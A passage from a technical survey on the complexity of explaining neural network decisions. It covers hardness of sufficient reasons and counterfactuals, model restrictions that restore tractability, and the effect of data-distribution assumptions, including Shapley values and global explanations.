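Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, proved that approximation is hard too. They study a common formulation in which a program has to minimise

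(h(x′) − target)² + λ · cost of the change,

where h is the network, x′ is the changed input and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the cost. Their theorem assumes binary inputs and a cost that is at most polynomial in the size of the network. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 2^(p(n)) of the minimum, for any polynomial p, where n is the number of neurons. This holds even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The same is true of sums of decision trees and of nearest-neighbour classifiers. Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result by Weng and colleagues from 2018, which ruled out only factors of about ln n for the size of the smallest change.

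Their proofs start from 3-SAT, which is SAT for formulas with three literals per clause. A short construction shows where such a large factor can come from. For a formula with m clauses, let

h(y) = −W · Σⱼ ϱ(1 − the sum of the literals in clause j)

and let the target be 0. If some assignment satisfies the formula, changing the input to that assignment reaches the target exactly, and only the cost remains. Otherwise at least one clause is always false, and the squared error is at least W². With 100 variables, a cost of 1 per changed feature and λ = 1, choosing W = 2⁵⁴ is enough to rule out a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. This W has only 17 digits, so the network is still easy to write down.

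The factor in this construction measures how badly a program can miss the target, not how many unnecessary changes it recommends. Any change that reaches the target alters at most d features, so it is within a factor of d of the smallest. It is hard to find a change that works at all, but a single run of the network is enough to confirm one.

Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of optimal ones, and note that existing heuristics often find useful ones. They leave open how hard the problem is for continuous features such as income.

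## Which restrictions on the network restore tractability?

Both hardness proofs turn a logical formula into a network, so they don't apply to classes of networks that can't represent formulas. Such a restriction can make it easier to check a given set of features or to find a small one. Both are easy for linear classifiers and simple additive models. For monotone classifiers and decision trees, checking is easy, but finding a smallest set remains NP-hard.

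### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight wᵢ and outputs 1 if the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is at least a threshold t. Each feature pushes the sum in the same direction whatever values the other features take, so we can rank the features just once.

Suppose that the decision is 1. The score of a feature is the amount by which flipping it would lower the weighted sum, so it is wᵢ if xᵢ = 1 and −wᵢ if xᵢ = 0. In the worst case for a set S, every feature outside S with a positive score flips and no other feature does. S is therefore a sufficient reason exactly if the positive scores outside S add up to at most the margin, which is the weighted sum minus t. We can find a smallest such S by sorting the features by score and fixing them from the highest down until the positive scores of the rest add up to at most the margin. Barceló and colleagues used this argument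 to prove that a smallest sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time.

Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, threshold 5 and input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is 6, so the margin is 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features fixed | Positive scores left outside | Sufficient? | Probability of keeping the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | no | 1/4 |
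| 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | no | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | no | 7/8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0 | yes | 1 |

The same order works for δ below 1 if the free features are set by fair coin flips. Suppose S contains feature j but not feature i, and i has the higher score. If we fix i instead of j, we can use the coin that determined whether i flips to determine whether j flips. A flip then lowers the sum by no more than before, so the probability of keeping the decision can't fall. The k features with the highest scores are therefore a best set of size k. In the example, fixing features 1 and 3 keeps the decision with probability 7/8, compared with 5/8 for the next best pair and 1/8 for the worst.

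Computing the probabilities exactly remains difficult. For a linear classifier, this amounts to counting how many subsets of a list of numbers sum to less than some limit, which is #P-hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact size of the smallest δ-relevant set unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

This hardness matters only if δ is extremely close to the probability of one of the sorted sets. The algorithm makes this unlikely by drawing a new threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. It then runs a binary search over the sorted sets, which works because the probability never falls along the sorted order, and estimates the probability of each set it visits by sampling. With probability at least 1 − β, the result is a smallest δ*-relevant set, and the running time grows roughly in proportion to d/(ε²β²).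 According to the paper, this was the first such result for any class of models.

Polynomial time can still be slow. The paper describes 500 features with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01 as computationally demanding, and its formula gives about 300 million samples for each set in the search. Much of this computation comes from requiring the set to be exactly the smallest for δ*. A slightly weaker guarantee, which the paper doesn't discuss, needs far fewer samples. It only requires the program to return a (δ − γ)-relevant set that is no larger than the smallest δ-relevant set, so the ordinary sampling check with a probability gap is enough. For 500 features, the binary search visits nine sets, and at γ = 0.1 it needs 1,382 samples for each to keep the total risk of an error below 1%.

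Even a small change in δ can greatly change the size of the smallest δ-relevant set. Subercaseaux and colleagues construct linear classifiers for which a small increase in δ multiplies this size by almost √d. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, a δ-relevant set from which no single feature can be removed is always subset-minimal. The algorithm that removes one feature at a time therefore works for linear classifiers below δ = 1 too, provided that its checks are exact, but it doesn't work for decision trees.

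A linear classifier can't compute XOR, or even (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), so it can't encode the formulas that a reduction from SAT requires.

### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a bank that grants a loan to an applicant without a high income. It should not refuse the loan if the same applicant has a high income. A ReLU network with no negative weights is always monotone. Building this property in is better than testing for it afterwards, because Audemard and colleagues show that identifying the monotone features of a neural network is intractable.

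For δ = 1, a single run of a monotone network checks whether a set is sufficient. If the decision is 1, we set the free features to 0, and if the output is still 1, no other values can change it. If the decision is 0, we set them to 1 instead. The algorithm that removes one feature at a time therefore finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason with d runs of the network and no solver.

The algorithm also works for δ below 1 with a probability gap. If the decision is 1, fixing a feature at 0 can never raise the probability of that decision, so the algorithm leaves out all features with the value 0. Fixing any of the others never lowers the probability. On decision trees it can, which is why the algorithm fails there. The algorithm needs about as many samples as testing the nested sets of a relevance map. With probability at least 2/3, it returns a (δ − γ)-relevant set that has no δ-relevant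 proper subset.

The inapproximability proof no longer works because it needs formulas in which setting a variable to 1 can make a true formula false. But finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, by a short reduction from the hitting-set problem. In that problem, we are given sets C₁, …, C_m and want to choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one of them.

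Given sets of features C₁, …, Cₘ, let the classifier output 1 if all the features in at least one Cⱼ are 1, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on the all-zeros input. If the features in S are fixed at 0 and the others can vary, the output can change to 1 if and only if some Cⱼ has no member in S. So S is a sufficient reason if and only if it contains a member of every Cⱼ, and the smallest sufficient reasons are the smallest hitting sets. The classifier needs only one hidden layer, with one ReLU per set and all weights equal to 0 or 1.

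A subset-minimal set can again be far larger than necessary. If the sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, …, {1, d}, the removal algorithm may return d − 1 features when feature 1 alone is enough.

A reasonable approximation is possible for this family of classifiers. The usual greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the feature that belongs to the most sets not yet hit, and its result is at most 1 + ln m times the smallest possible size, where m is the number of sets. For 1,000 sets, this factor is about 7.9. But the algorithm needs an explicit list of the sets, and a deeper monotone network can represent exponentially many.

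### Neural additive models

A neural additive model replaces each weight of a linear classifier with a small network that reads one feature:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

The decision is 1 if F(x) is at least 0. The model can treat a feature in a complicated way, for instance by giving middle-aged applicants the highest score, but the effect of age can't depend on income.

Let Δᵢ be the most that changing feature i can move the score towards the opposite decision. The features don't interact, so these worst-case changes add up. A set S is a sufficient reason for a positive decision exactly when the values Δᵢ outside S add up to at most F(x). Suppose that F(x) = 1 and the four features have the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Fixing only the first feature leaves a total of 1.1, which exceeds F(x). Fixing the first two leaves 0.5, so they form a smallest sufficient reason. The algorithm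 is the same as for linear classifiers, except that it sorts the features by Δᵢ instead of by their scores.

The remaining step is to compute each Δᵢ accurately enough, which involves only a network with one input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) reports from earlier work that a linear number of verification queries is enough to find a smallest sufficient reason. For general networks, where the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, the number is exponential in the worst case.

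Refaeli and colleagues then consider models whose components can take several features as input. The order of a model is the largest number of features that any one component takes. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again at some constant order, which does not depend on how many features the model has.

For binary features, order three is enough. This follows from the earlier Σ₂ᵖ construction, in which each choice variable became a pair of features uᵢ and vᵢ. Suppose that there are k pairs and that the formula is an OR of m terms, each an AND of three literals. The underlying problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete for such formulas. We use the score

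−½ + Σⱼ ϱ(the sum of the literals in term j − 2) + Σᵢ [ϱ(vᵢ − uᵢ) − (k + m) ϱ(uᵢ − vᵢ)].

A pair with uᵢ = 1 and vᵢ = 0 subtracts k + m, which is more than the other components can add, so the output is 0. If no pair has these values but some pair has uᵢ = 0 and vᵢ = 1, that pair adds 1 and the output is 1. If uᵢ = vᵢ for every pair, the score is positive if and only if some term is true. These are the three rules of the earlier classifier, and each component depends on at most three features.

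The construction requires overlapping terms that link most of the features. Refaeli and colleagues show that the problem is tractable if the interactions split the features into separate groups of at most s features. Their method treats each group as a single component and uses verification to bound how far the group can move the score for every choice of free features within it. A mixed-integer program then selects the smallest set of features to fix so that the total possible change in score stays within the margin. For constant s, the number of solver calls is linear in the size of the model, and the result is a true smallest sufficient reason.

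If the groups overlap, the same method still works for a stricter kind of explanation, which the paper calls strongly sufficient. The decision then has to survive even if each component can choose its own value for a free feature. Take two components that share the free feature x₂, with these scores:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First component | −2 | 3 |
| Second component | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

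The total is positive for both values of x₂, so fixing the other two features is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because the total is −4 when x₂ = 0 in the first component and x₂ = 1 in the second. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, where the guarantee covered changes of up to 0.1 around the input. On the German Credit dataset, the smallest sufficient reasons of the models with separate groups contained 31.3% of the features on average, compared with 54.8% for the better of two programs that remove one feature at a time. Some of those programs' runs may have stopped early, because their mean running times came close to an hour on several datasets, which suggests a time limit. On the Diabetes dataset, where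 every method averaged under 80 seconds, the figures were closer, at 8.8% and 9.7% respectively.

Restricting the models to separate groups of features reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with models that include all pairs of features, and on three datasets the restricted models did slightly better. Images would be a harder test, because a network that recognises objects has to combine neighbouring pixels, and these combinations would probably join all the pixels into one group.

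### Decision trees and circuits that make counting easy

For a decision tree, we can easily compute the exact probability that fixing a set of features keeps the decision. We discard the branches that contradict the fixed features. A remaining leaf whose path tests f free features is reached with probability 2^(−f), and we add up these probabilities for the leaves that give the original decision. This removes the PP part of NP^PP but leaves the search for a set. Arenas and colleagues proved that, for trees, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Barceló and colleagues had already shown that finding a smallest set is NP-hard at δ = 1.

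The hitting-set problem shows why easy counting isn't enough. The tree has one feature for each element and a selector feature zⱼ for each set Cⱼ. It reads z₁, z₂ and so on until it finds a selector that is 0. If that selector is zⱼ, the tree reads the features for the elements of Cⱼ and outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. If every selector is 1, it outputs 0. In the input we want to explain, every selector is 1 and every other feature is 0.

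The opponent can change the decision exactly when, for some j, zⱼ and every member of Cⱼ are free. Fixing zⱼ protects only Cⱼ, and fixing any member of Cⱼ also protects it, so a smallest sufficient reason has the same size as a smallest hitting set. The tree is small, and checking any set of fixed features takes linear time. However, the value of fixing a feature depends on which sets the other fixed features already hit, so the search cannot follow a single ranking of the features as it can for a linear classifier.

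Below δ = 1, even a rough approximation is intractable. Kozachinskiy needed a new proof of this for decision trees because the proof for circuits relies on satisfiability being hard, and a tree's satisfiability is easy to check by looking for a leaf labelled 1. The new proof starts from a version of SAT in which every clause must contain exactly one true variable. For a suitable clause length, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some assignment satisfies every clause from those where no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses.

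A small tree can't check every clause, so it checks one at random. It reads some features as random bits to select a clause, then reads the variables in that clause. Leaving a variable free represents "true" and fixing it at 1 represents "false". If a perfect solution exists, some set makes the tree output 1 with probability 7/8. If not, the best probability is lower, but perhaps only by an amount proportional to 1/√(ln m), where m is the number of clauses.

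To widen this difference, the full tree repeats the test on independent copies of the features, on the order of log m times, and outputs 1 if enough of the tests do. The best probability is then close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. As in the proof for circuits, combining the tree's output by OR with a long AND of new features turns this difference in probability into a difference in size. The repetitions make the tree's depth proportional to log² m, so it can have more than polynomially many leaves. The theorem therefore has to assume that SAT has no algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial time.

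Other representations also make counting easy and can be much more compact than trees. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is like a decision tree in which several branches may lead to the same node. A tree needs 2¹⁰⁰ leaves to decide whether the number of ones among 100 bits is odd, but a BDD needs only about 200 nodes. A d-DNNF circuit (for deterministic decomposable negation normal form) consists of AND and OR gates. The inputs of an AND gate have no features in common, so their probabilities multiply, and the inputs of an OR gate are never true at the same time, so their probabilities add. One pass through the circuit therefore gives the exact probability for any set.

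Decision trees are a special case of these representations, so the search is no easier for the representations than for trees. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that efficient counting does not remove the inapproximability. They also explain why a known method for BDDs doesn't extend to δ below 1. The method can work through the diagram one feature at a time because a set that leaves feature j free is a sufficient reason exactly if it is one both when feature j is 0 and when it is 1. For δ-relevance, only the average of the probabilities for these two values has to reach δ, so one of them may be far below it.

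Listing all the subset-minimal sufficient reasons for a decision also appears to be hard. In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) study circuits that generalise decision trees and many BDDs. They give an algorithm that lists the prime implicants of the whole function, taking polynomially bounded time to produce any given number of them. The sufficient reasons are only the prime implicants that fit one particular input, and an efficient way to list those would also give an efficient way to list all minimal hitting sets, which is a long-standing open problem.

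Trees and these circuits can represent every logical function, but translating a ReLU network into one of them can make the representation exponentially larger.

### Limits on depth, weights and width

Limiting depth or the size of the weights doesn't help, because the hard cases already have few layers and small weights. Wäldchen and colleagues add that ruling them out with such coarse limits "would go against the idea of neural networks". Even a single hidden layer is enough for the earlier reduction from SAT. With the clause ReLUs vⱼ, the classifier F AND t outputs 1 exactly if

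t − 1 − v₁ − … − v_m ≥ 0

Checking a given set therefore stays hard.

Audemard and colleagues studied an extreme limit on the weights, the binarized network, in which every weight between units and every unit's output is −1 or 1. They considered nine tasks, including finding one subset-minimal sufficient reason and counting the inputs in a class. Unless P = NP, none of the nine is tractable for binarized networks, although all are tractable for decision trees.

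Limiting the number of ReLUs doesn't make a smallest set easy to find either, if the weights can be large. With two ReLUs, a network can require two linear conditions at once, and this already makes finding a smallest sufficient reason NP-hard. The reduction starts from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equally many members and equal totals. For the list 1, 2, 4, 5, take the classifier that outputs 1 if both

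11y₁ + 12y₂ + 14y₃ + 15y₄ ≥ 26 and 9y₁ + 8y₂ + 6y₃ + 5y₄ ≥ 14.

Each weight is 10 plus the feature's number in the first condition and 10 minus that number in the second. Each condition's threshold is half the total of its weights. On the all-ones input, the worst case sets every free feature to 0, so the fixed features must meet both conditions alone. For two fixed features, the first condition requires their numbers to add up to at least 6 and the second requires at most 6, so the sum must be exactly 6. The only sufficient reasons with two features are therefore the feature sets {1, 4} and {2, 3}, whose numbers give the split 1 + 5 = 2 + 4. The same construction works for lists of any length, and the numbers in the hard cases have many digits.

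Limiting both the width of the first layer and its weights makes the problem tractable. Suppose the first layer has w ReLUs and its weights are −1, 0 or 1. Each feature then has w weights in that layer, with only 3^w possible combinations. Two features with the same combination and the same value in the input are interchangeable, so there are at most 2 · 3^w kinds of feature. Only the number of fixed features of each kind matters, which leaves at most (d + 1)^(2·3^w) cases to try. The sums in the first layer are integers between −d and d, so a program can compute the exact probability for each case by counting. For fixed w, it finds a smallest δ-relevant set in polynomial time, for every δ.

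The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. The exponent is already 18 when w = 2, and such a network can distinguish only nine groups of pixels.

The goal in parameterised complexity is a better running time, in which the parameter may contribute a huge factor but does not affect the power of d. One algorithm with such a running time checks sufficient reasons when the features are real numbers from an interval. The n ReLUs can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations, and for each combination a linear program determines whether the decision can change, as in the reachability problem. One check takes about a million linear programs with 20 ReLUs, but is infeasible with 1,000. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes at most d times as many linear programs as one check.

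### Smoothing

Smoothing averages the network's output over many partly hidden inputs and places no limit on the network itself. Xue and colleagues applied this idea to feature-relevance explanations in 2023, and Jin and colleagues developed it further in 2025. The program hides a feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline value. To score a set S, it hides every feature outside S and independently hides each feature in S with probability 1 − λ. It runs the network on many such draws and averages the scores.

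Adding a feature to S changes this average by at most λ, because the draw hides the new feature with probability 1 − λ, and otherwise the network's score, which lies between 0 and 1, changes by at most 1. Adding r features therefore changes the average by at most λr. If the smoothed score of S is 0.9, the decision threshold is 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the decision stays the same when we reveal any 39 more features.

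This is a worst-case guarantee for every network, but it doesn't make S a sufficient reason, because it covers revealing the true values of other features, not replacing them with arbitrary ones. It also doesn't ensure that S is small, and it doesn't apply to sets whose smoothed score is close to the threshold.

A strong guarantee requires a small λ, which reduces accuracy. At λ = 0.01, the network has to classify images with only about one pixel in a hundred visible. At λ = 0.25 far more pixels are visible, but with the same smoothed score of 0.9 the guarantee covers only one additional feature. Covering all the remaining pixels in a 1,000-pixel image would require a λ of about 0.0004, and most draws would then show no pixels. The loss in accuracy depends on how well the network classifies inputs with hidden features, and for some functions smoothing lowers the score drastically. If the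 network computes an AND of ten features and λ = ½, smoothing lowers its score on the all-ones input from 1 to 1/1,024.

### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | Step of the proofs it blocks | Promise it restores | What stays hard | Cost in expressive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Encoding formulas | Smallest at δ = 1; smallest for a threshold close to δ below 1 | Exact probabilities | No interactions between features |
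| Monotone classifier | Formulas with NOT | Subset-minimal at δ = 1, and below 1 with a probability gap | Smallest | More of a feature can never count against the output 1 |
| Additive model of order one | Gates with two or more inputs | Smallest at δ = 1, with a linear number of verification queries | Exact probabilities below δ = 1 | No interactions between features |
| Additive model with separate groups of at most s features | Terms that link many features | Smallest at δ = 1, with a linear number of solver calls for constant s | Large groups | No interactions between groups |
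| Decision tree, BDD or d-DNNF circuit | Counting | Exact check of any set; subset-minimal at δ = 1 | Smallest; good approximations below δ = 1 | Some functions need exponential size |
| Fixed depth or bounded weights | None | None | Checking and searching | Small, since formulas still fit |
| Few first-layer ReLUs with small weights | Encoding long formulas | Smallest for every δ, in impractical polynomial time | Wider first layers | Only a few kinds of feature |
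| Smoothing | Large jumps in the score from one feature | Stability when up to r more features are revealed | Small size | No strong dependence on single features |

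## Which assumptions about the data distribution restore tractability?

The hardness theorems don't account for the data that real networks are trained on, so a realistic assumption about that data might restore some guarantees. The data distribution determines both how a program fills in the features outside a set S and which inputs people want explained.

Simplifying the filling distribution doesn't help, because the hardness proofs already use the simplest one, independent fair bits. Independent bits with other probabilities are no better, as the example with a flip probability of 0.1 showed. Assumptions about the distribution of the inputs being explained are more promising, because the theorems require an algorithm to succeed on every input, whereas a user may be satisfied if it succeeds on most.

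### Passing a distribution through the layers

Sampling only estimates the probability that a decision stays the same. To get an exact value, we could try to follow the distribution of the free features through the network, layer by layer. If these features are jointly Gaussian, the weighted sums in the first layer are Gaussian too, and their means and variances are easy to calculate.

The ReLU is the problem because its output is not Gaussian even when its input is. Let z be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then ϱ(z) is exactly 0 half the time, and otherwise it follows the right half of the bell curve. A Gaussian with positive variance gives every single value probability 0, so ϱ(z) is not Gaussian. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as ϱ(z) (about 0.40 and 0.34) puts about a quarter of its probability below 0, although ϱ(z) is never negative. If the decision is whether ϱ(z)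 is positive, the true probability of a yes is 1/2, but this Gaussian gives about 3/4.

A richer family of distributions might seem to solve this, for instance one that includes bell curves cut off at 0. But the next layer adds several of these together and cuts them off again. Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, proved that no reasonable family works. Take a family whose members depend continuously on a fixed number of parameters, and suppose that every ReLU layer turns every member into another member. Then at least one of the following holds:

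- The layers have a width of one, so that each contains a single neuron.
- Every distribution in the family has finite support, meaning that it is a list of points with probabilities.
- The parametrisation is not locally Lipschitz, which means that tiny changes in the parameters can cause disproportionately large changes in the distribution.

The proof uses layers to bend a distribution into a chain of any number of line segments, with any lengths. For example, a chain of 12 segments whose last segment has length 1 has 11 free lengths, so a family with only 10 parameters can't describe all such chains. Wild parametrisations are an exception because a function that is only continuous can map a few parameters onto a space with more dimensions, as when a curve fills a square. Macdonald and Wäldchen construct an example of each of the three exceptions, so none of them can be left out of the theorem.

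This rules out an exact method that carries a fixed number of well-behaved parameters through arbitrary layers, whether or not P = NP. It doesn't rule out approximations, though a program that replaces the distribution with a Gaussian after every layer has no guarantee on the accumulated error.

Sampling still works because of the second exception, finite support. If we draw 220 completions, each layer maps them to 220 points, some of which may coincide, and we can calculate these points exactly. The only error comes from the initial draw. Independent fair bits also have finite support, but with 100 free bits it contains about 10³⁰ points.

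### Filling in realistic values

A network's response to random pixels may have little to do with how it recognises a cat, so it seems natural to consider only realistic completions. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, model this restriction with a detector, a second classifier that accepts realistic inputs and rejects all others. A set S of features is a sufficient reason relative to the detector if every accepted input that agrees with x on S gets the same decision as x.

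If a detector rejects unrealistic images, a sufficient reason only has to hold for the completions that the detector accepts. Every ordinary sufficient reason still qualifies, so the smallest one can shrink but not grow. One example in the literature is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Without a detector, a set of pixels may fail to be sufficient just because someone could complete the image with part of a cat. Similarly, if the detector rejects pictures with adversarial patches, an explanation of "cat" no longer has to include background pixels to rule those patches out.

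The explanations may improve, but they generally become harder to find. The table gives Amir and colleagues' results for a linear classifier and a free binary decision diagram (a generalisation of decision trees) when the detector is a ReLU network.

| Task | Classifier | No detector | Network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | Linear | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
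| Smallest sufficient reason | Decision diagram | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Either | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Number of completions that flip it | Linear | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Number of completions that flip it | Decision diagram | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

If the classifier is itself a ReLU network, a detector leaves these complexity classes unchanged.

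The general theorem behind the table is that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier relative to a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. To see why, take any network g with g(x) = 1. Let the classifier output 1 only on x, which even a linear classifier can do, and let the detector accept x and every input on which g outputs 0. A set S then fails to be a sufficient reason exactly when some input that agrees with x on S makes g output 0. This trivial classifier therefore has the same sufficient reasons as g.

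Even a linear detector can make the problem hard. Suppose the input is four zeros and the bits have weights 1, 2, 4 and 5. The classifier's decision changes if the weighted sum reaches 6, and the detector accepts an input as realistic if the sum is at most 6. To change the decision with a realistic input, we have to flip bits whose weights add up to exactly 6. For longer lists of weights, finding such bits is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The proof by Amir and colleagues uses the classifier and the detector in this way, to bound a sum from below and from above.

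These are worst cases over detectors, and a very simple detector can make the problem easier. If the detector accepts only x and the points of a finite dataset, a set S is sufficient exactly when, for every data point with a different decision from x, it contains a feature on which that point differs from x. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting-set problem again, so the greedy algorithm comes within the same logarithmic factor of the smallest size. This works for every network and requires only one run of the network per data point.

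The guarantee is limited because a finite dataset leaves most combinations of features untested. If the features behaved like fair coin flips, each fixed feature would exclude about half of the remaining points. About ten features would then separate x from 1,000 other inputs, whatever the network computes. Such a set of features can show how x differs from the rest of the dataset rather than what the network relied on.

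A program can avoid this by copying the missing features from a random data point, whether or not that point agrees with x on S. But then the hardness returns. Bassan and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a bounded approximation factor for the smallest set, even if the dataset contains a single point. With one point, this amounts to filling in a fixed baseline, for which the search was already hard. ("Bounded" has to mean independent of the number of features, since the set of all d features still achieves the factor d.)

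### Shapley values under different distributions

Shapley values also depend on how a program fills in missing features, and assuming that features are independent makes the values easier to compute for some models. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, for independent features, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output.

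One direction is the earlier observation that the Shapley values add up to Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)]. The other direction is more surprising, because a Shapley value is an average over exponentially many sets. For each size k, we need the sum of the expected scores over all sets of that size. Call this sum v_k. Now fix each feature independently with probability q and draw it at random otherwise. With n features, the expected score is

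Σ_k q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) v_k.

Because the features are independent, the sum is also an ordinary expected score in which each feature's probability of taking its value in x rises from p to q + (1 − q)p. A program that can compute expected scores can therefore compute the sum for any q. Doing this for n + 1 values of q gives n + 1 linear equations, whose solution is v₀, …, v_n. To get the Shapley value of a binary feature i, we apply this procedure to the other features twice, once with feature i fixed at each of its two values.

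When features are independent, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees and d-DNNF circuits, because their expected outputs are easy to compute. Logistic regression outputs a smooth function of a weighted sum, and Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its expected value is #P-hard even when the inputs are independent fair bits. Independence doesn't make Shapley values tractable for ReLU networks either, because the earlier proof of #P-hardness already uses fair bits.

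If the features are dependent, exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a trivial model. In a naive Bayes distribution, one variable influences all the others, which are otherwise independent, as when a disease causes several symptoms. If the model just outputs whether the disease is present, it is NP-hard to decide whether the disease variable's Shapley value exceeds a given threshold. Bayes' rule quickly gives the probability of the disease for any set of known symptoms. But this probability depends on which symptoms the set contains, not just on how many, and the Shapley value combines exponentially many such probabilities. The proof reduces from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal totals.

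The same paper shows that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard when the distribution is a finite dataset, even for a model that outputs a single feature. Computing the expected output takes only one pass through the data, so the equivalence between the two problems depends on the features being independent.

These results concern exact values. With a naive Bayes distribution or a finite dataset, we can quickly compute the expected score for any set of fixed features, so averaging over random feature orders still gives good estimates.

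### One set for all inputs

The second place where a distribution enters is the choice of inputs. Instead of asking how well a set S preserves the decision on one input, we can average over all of them:

V(S) = E_x[ P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ],

where x and y come from the same distribution. Bassan and colleagues call S a global δ-sufficient reason if V(S) is at least δ, and show that averaging removes the main obstacle to the algorithm that removes one feature at a time.

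Fixing an additional feature can lower the probability for one input, but it never lowers V. Suppose that Φ outputs 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that it outputs 1 given the features in S. Two random inputs that agree on S then get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)², so

V(S) = 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)].

The term p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the output remains when we know the features in S. Learning another feature may increase the uncertainty in particular cases, but it can't do so on average. This holds for every distribution, including those with dependent features. In the earlier example, y₁ OR NOT y₂ with fair bits, fixing y₂ has these effects:

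| Input | Output | Probability with nothing fixed | Probability with y₂ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Average | | 5/8 | 3/4 |

The removal algorithm therefore returns a subset-minimal global set for every δ, provided that it can compute V. Computing V takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any fast model if the distribution is a finite dataset. However, finding a subset-minimal δ-relevant set for a single input remains intractable for decision trees with independent features and for neural networks with a finite dataset.

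To find a *small* global set, however, Bassan and colleagues do need independent features. They also consider submodular set functions, where the gain from adding a feature never grows as the set gets larger, and supermodular ones, where the gain never shrinks. In addition, they study contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that change the decision with probability at least δ when we randomise them and keep everything else fixed.

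| Objective | Can adding a feature lower it? | With independent features |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, one input | Yes | Neither submodular nor supermodular in general |
| Contrastive, one input | Yes | Neither submodular nor supermodular in general |
| Sufficient, average over inputs | No | Supermodular |
| Contrastive, average over inputs | No | Submodular |

The third row has an elementary explanation. When the features are independent, we can divide the variation in the output into non-negative parts, one for each group of features that jointly produce it. V(S) then equals a constant plus twice the sum of the parts whose groups lie entirely inside S. A new feature completes more groups if S already contains many features, so it raises V by more. In the table's example, fixing y₂ raises V by 1/8 if it comes first and by 1/4 if y₁ is already fixed. This can fail without independence. If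 y₂ is always a copy of y₁ and the model outputs y₁, fixing y₂ raises V by 1/2 if it comes first and by 0 if y₁ is already fixed.

The last row follows from the third, because a set is a good contrastive reason exactly when the features outside it are a poor sufficient reason. Submodular functions suit greedy search, which repeatedly adds the feature with the largest gain. If the smallest contrastive set for δ has k* features, a standard argument shows that greedy search reaches at least 0.9δ with 2.31k* features, rounded up. For the full δ, Bassan and colleagues give an approximation factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

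Greedy search is less reliable for sufficient reasons. If the model computes y₁ XOR y₂ on fair bits and ignores many other features, V is 1/2 for the empty set and for every single feature. The first step is then arbitrary, and the algorithm may add every irrelevant feature before it includes both y₁ and y₂. The guarantee for sufficient reasons therefore has an extra term that compares a feature's gain when it is added first with its gain when it is added last. The paper's formula divides the last gain by the first. For a supermodular function, this would keep the extra term at or below 1, which can't be right for functions close to XOR, so the ratio should be inverted.

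The paper's constant approximation factors depend on both independent features and a finite dataset. Taken literally, these assumptions make the problem small enough to solve by exhaustive search. If several features are independent, every combination of their values must occur in the dataset. A dataset of 1,000 points can therefore have at most nine independent binary features that vary, and a program could try all 512 subsets of them.

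A global set also has to use the same features across inputs, whereas a δ-relevant set is chosen for a single input. If V(S) is at least 0.99, then S is 0.9-relevant for at least 90% of inputs. For example, a selector with three address bits and eight data bits outputs the data bit that the address picks out. Every input has a sufficient reason of four features, the three address bits and the selected data bit, but the smallest global 0.9-sufficient reason has ten of the eleven features. Similarly, a cat can be anywhere in a photograph, so a set of pixels that works for most photographs would probably have to cover most of the frame.

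### A different set for each random input

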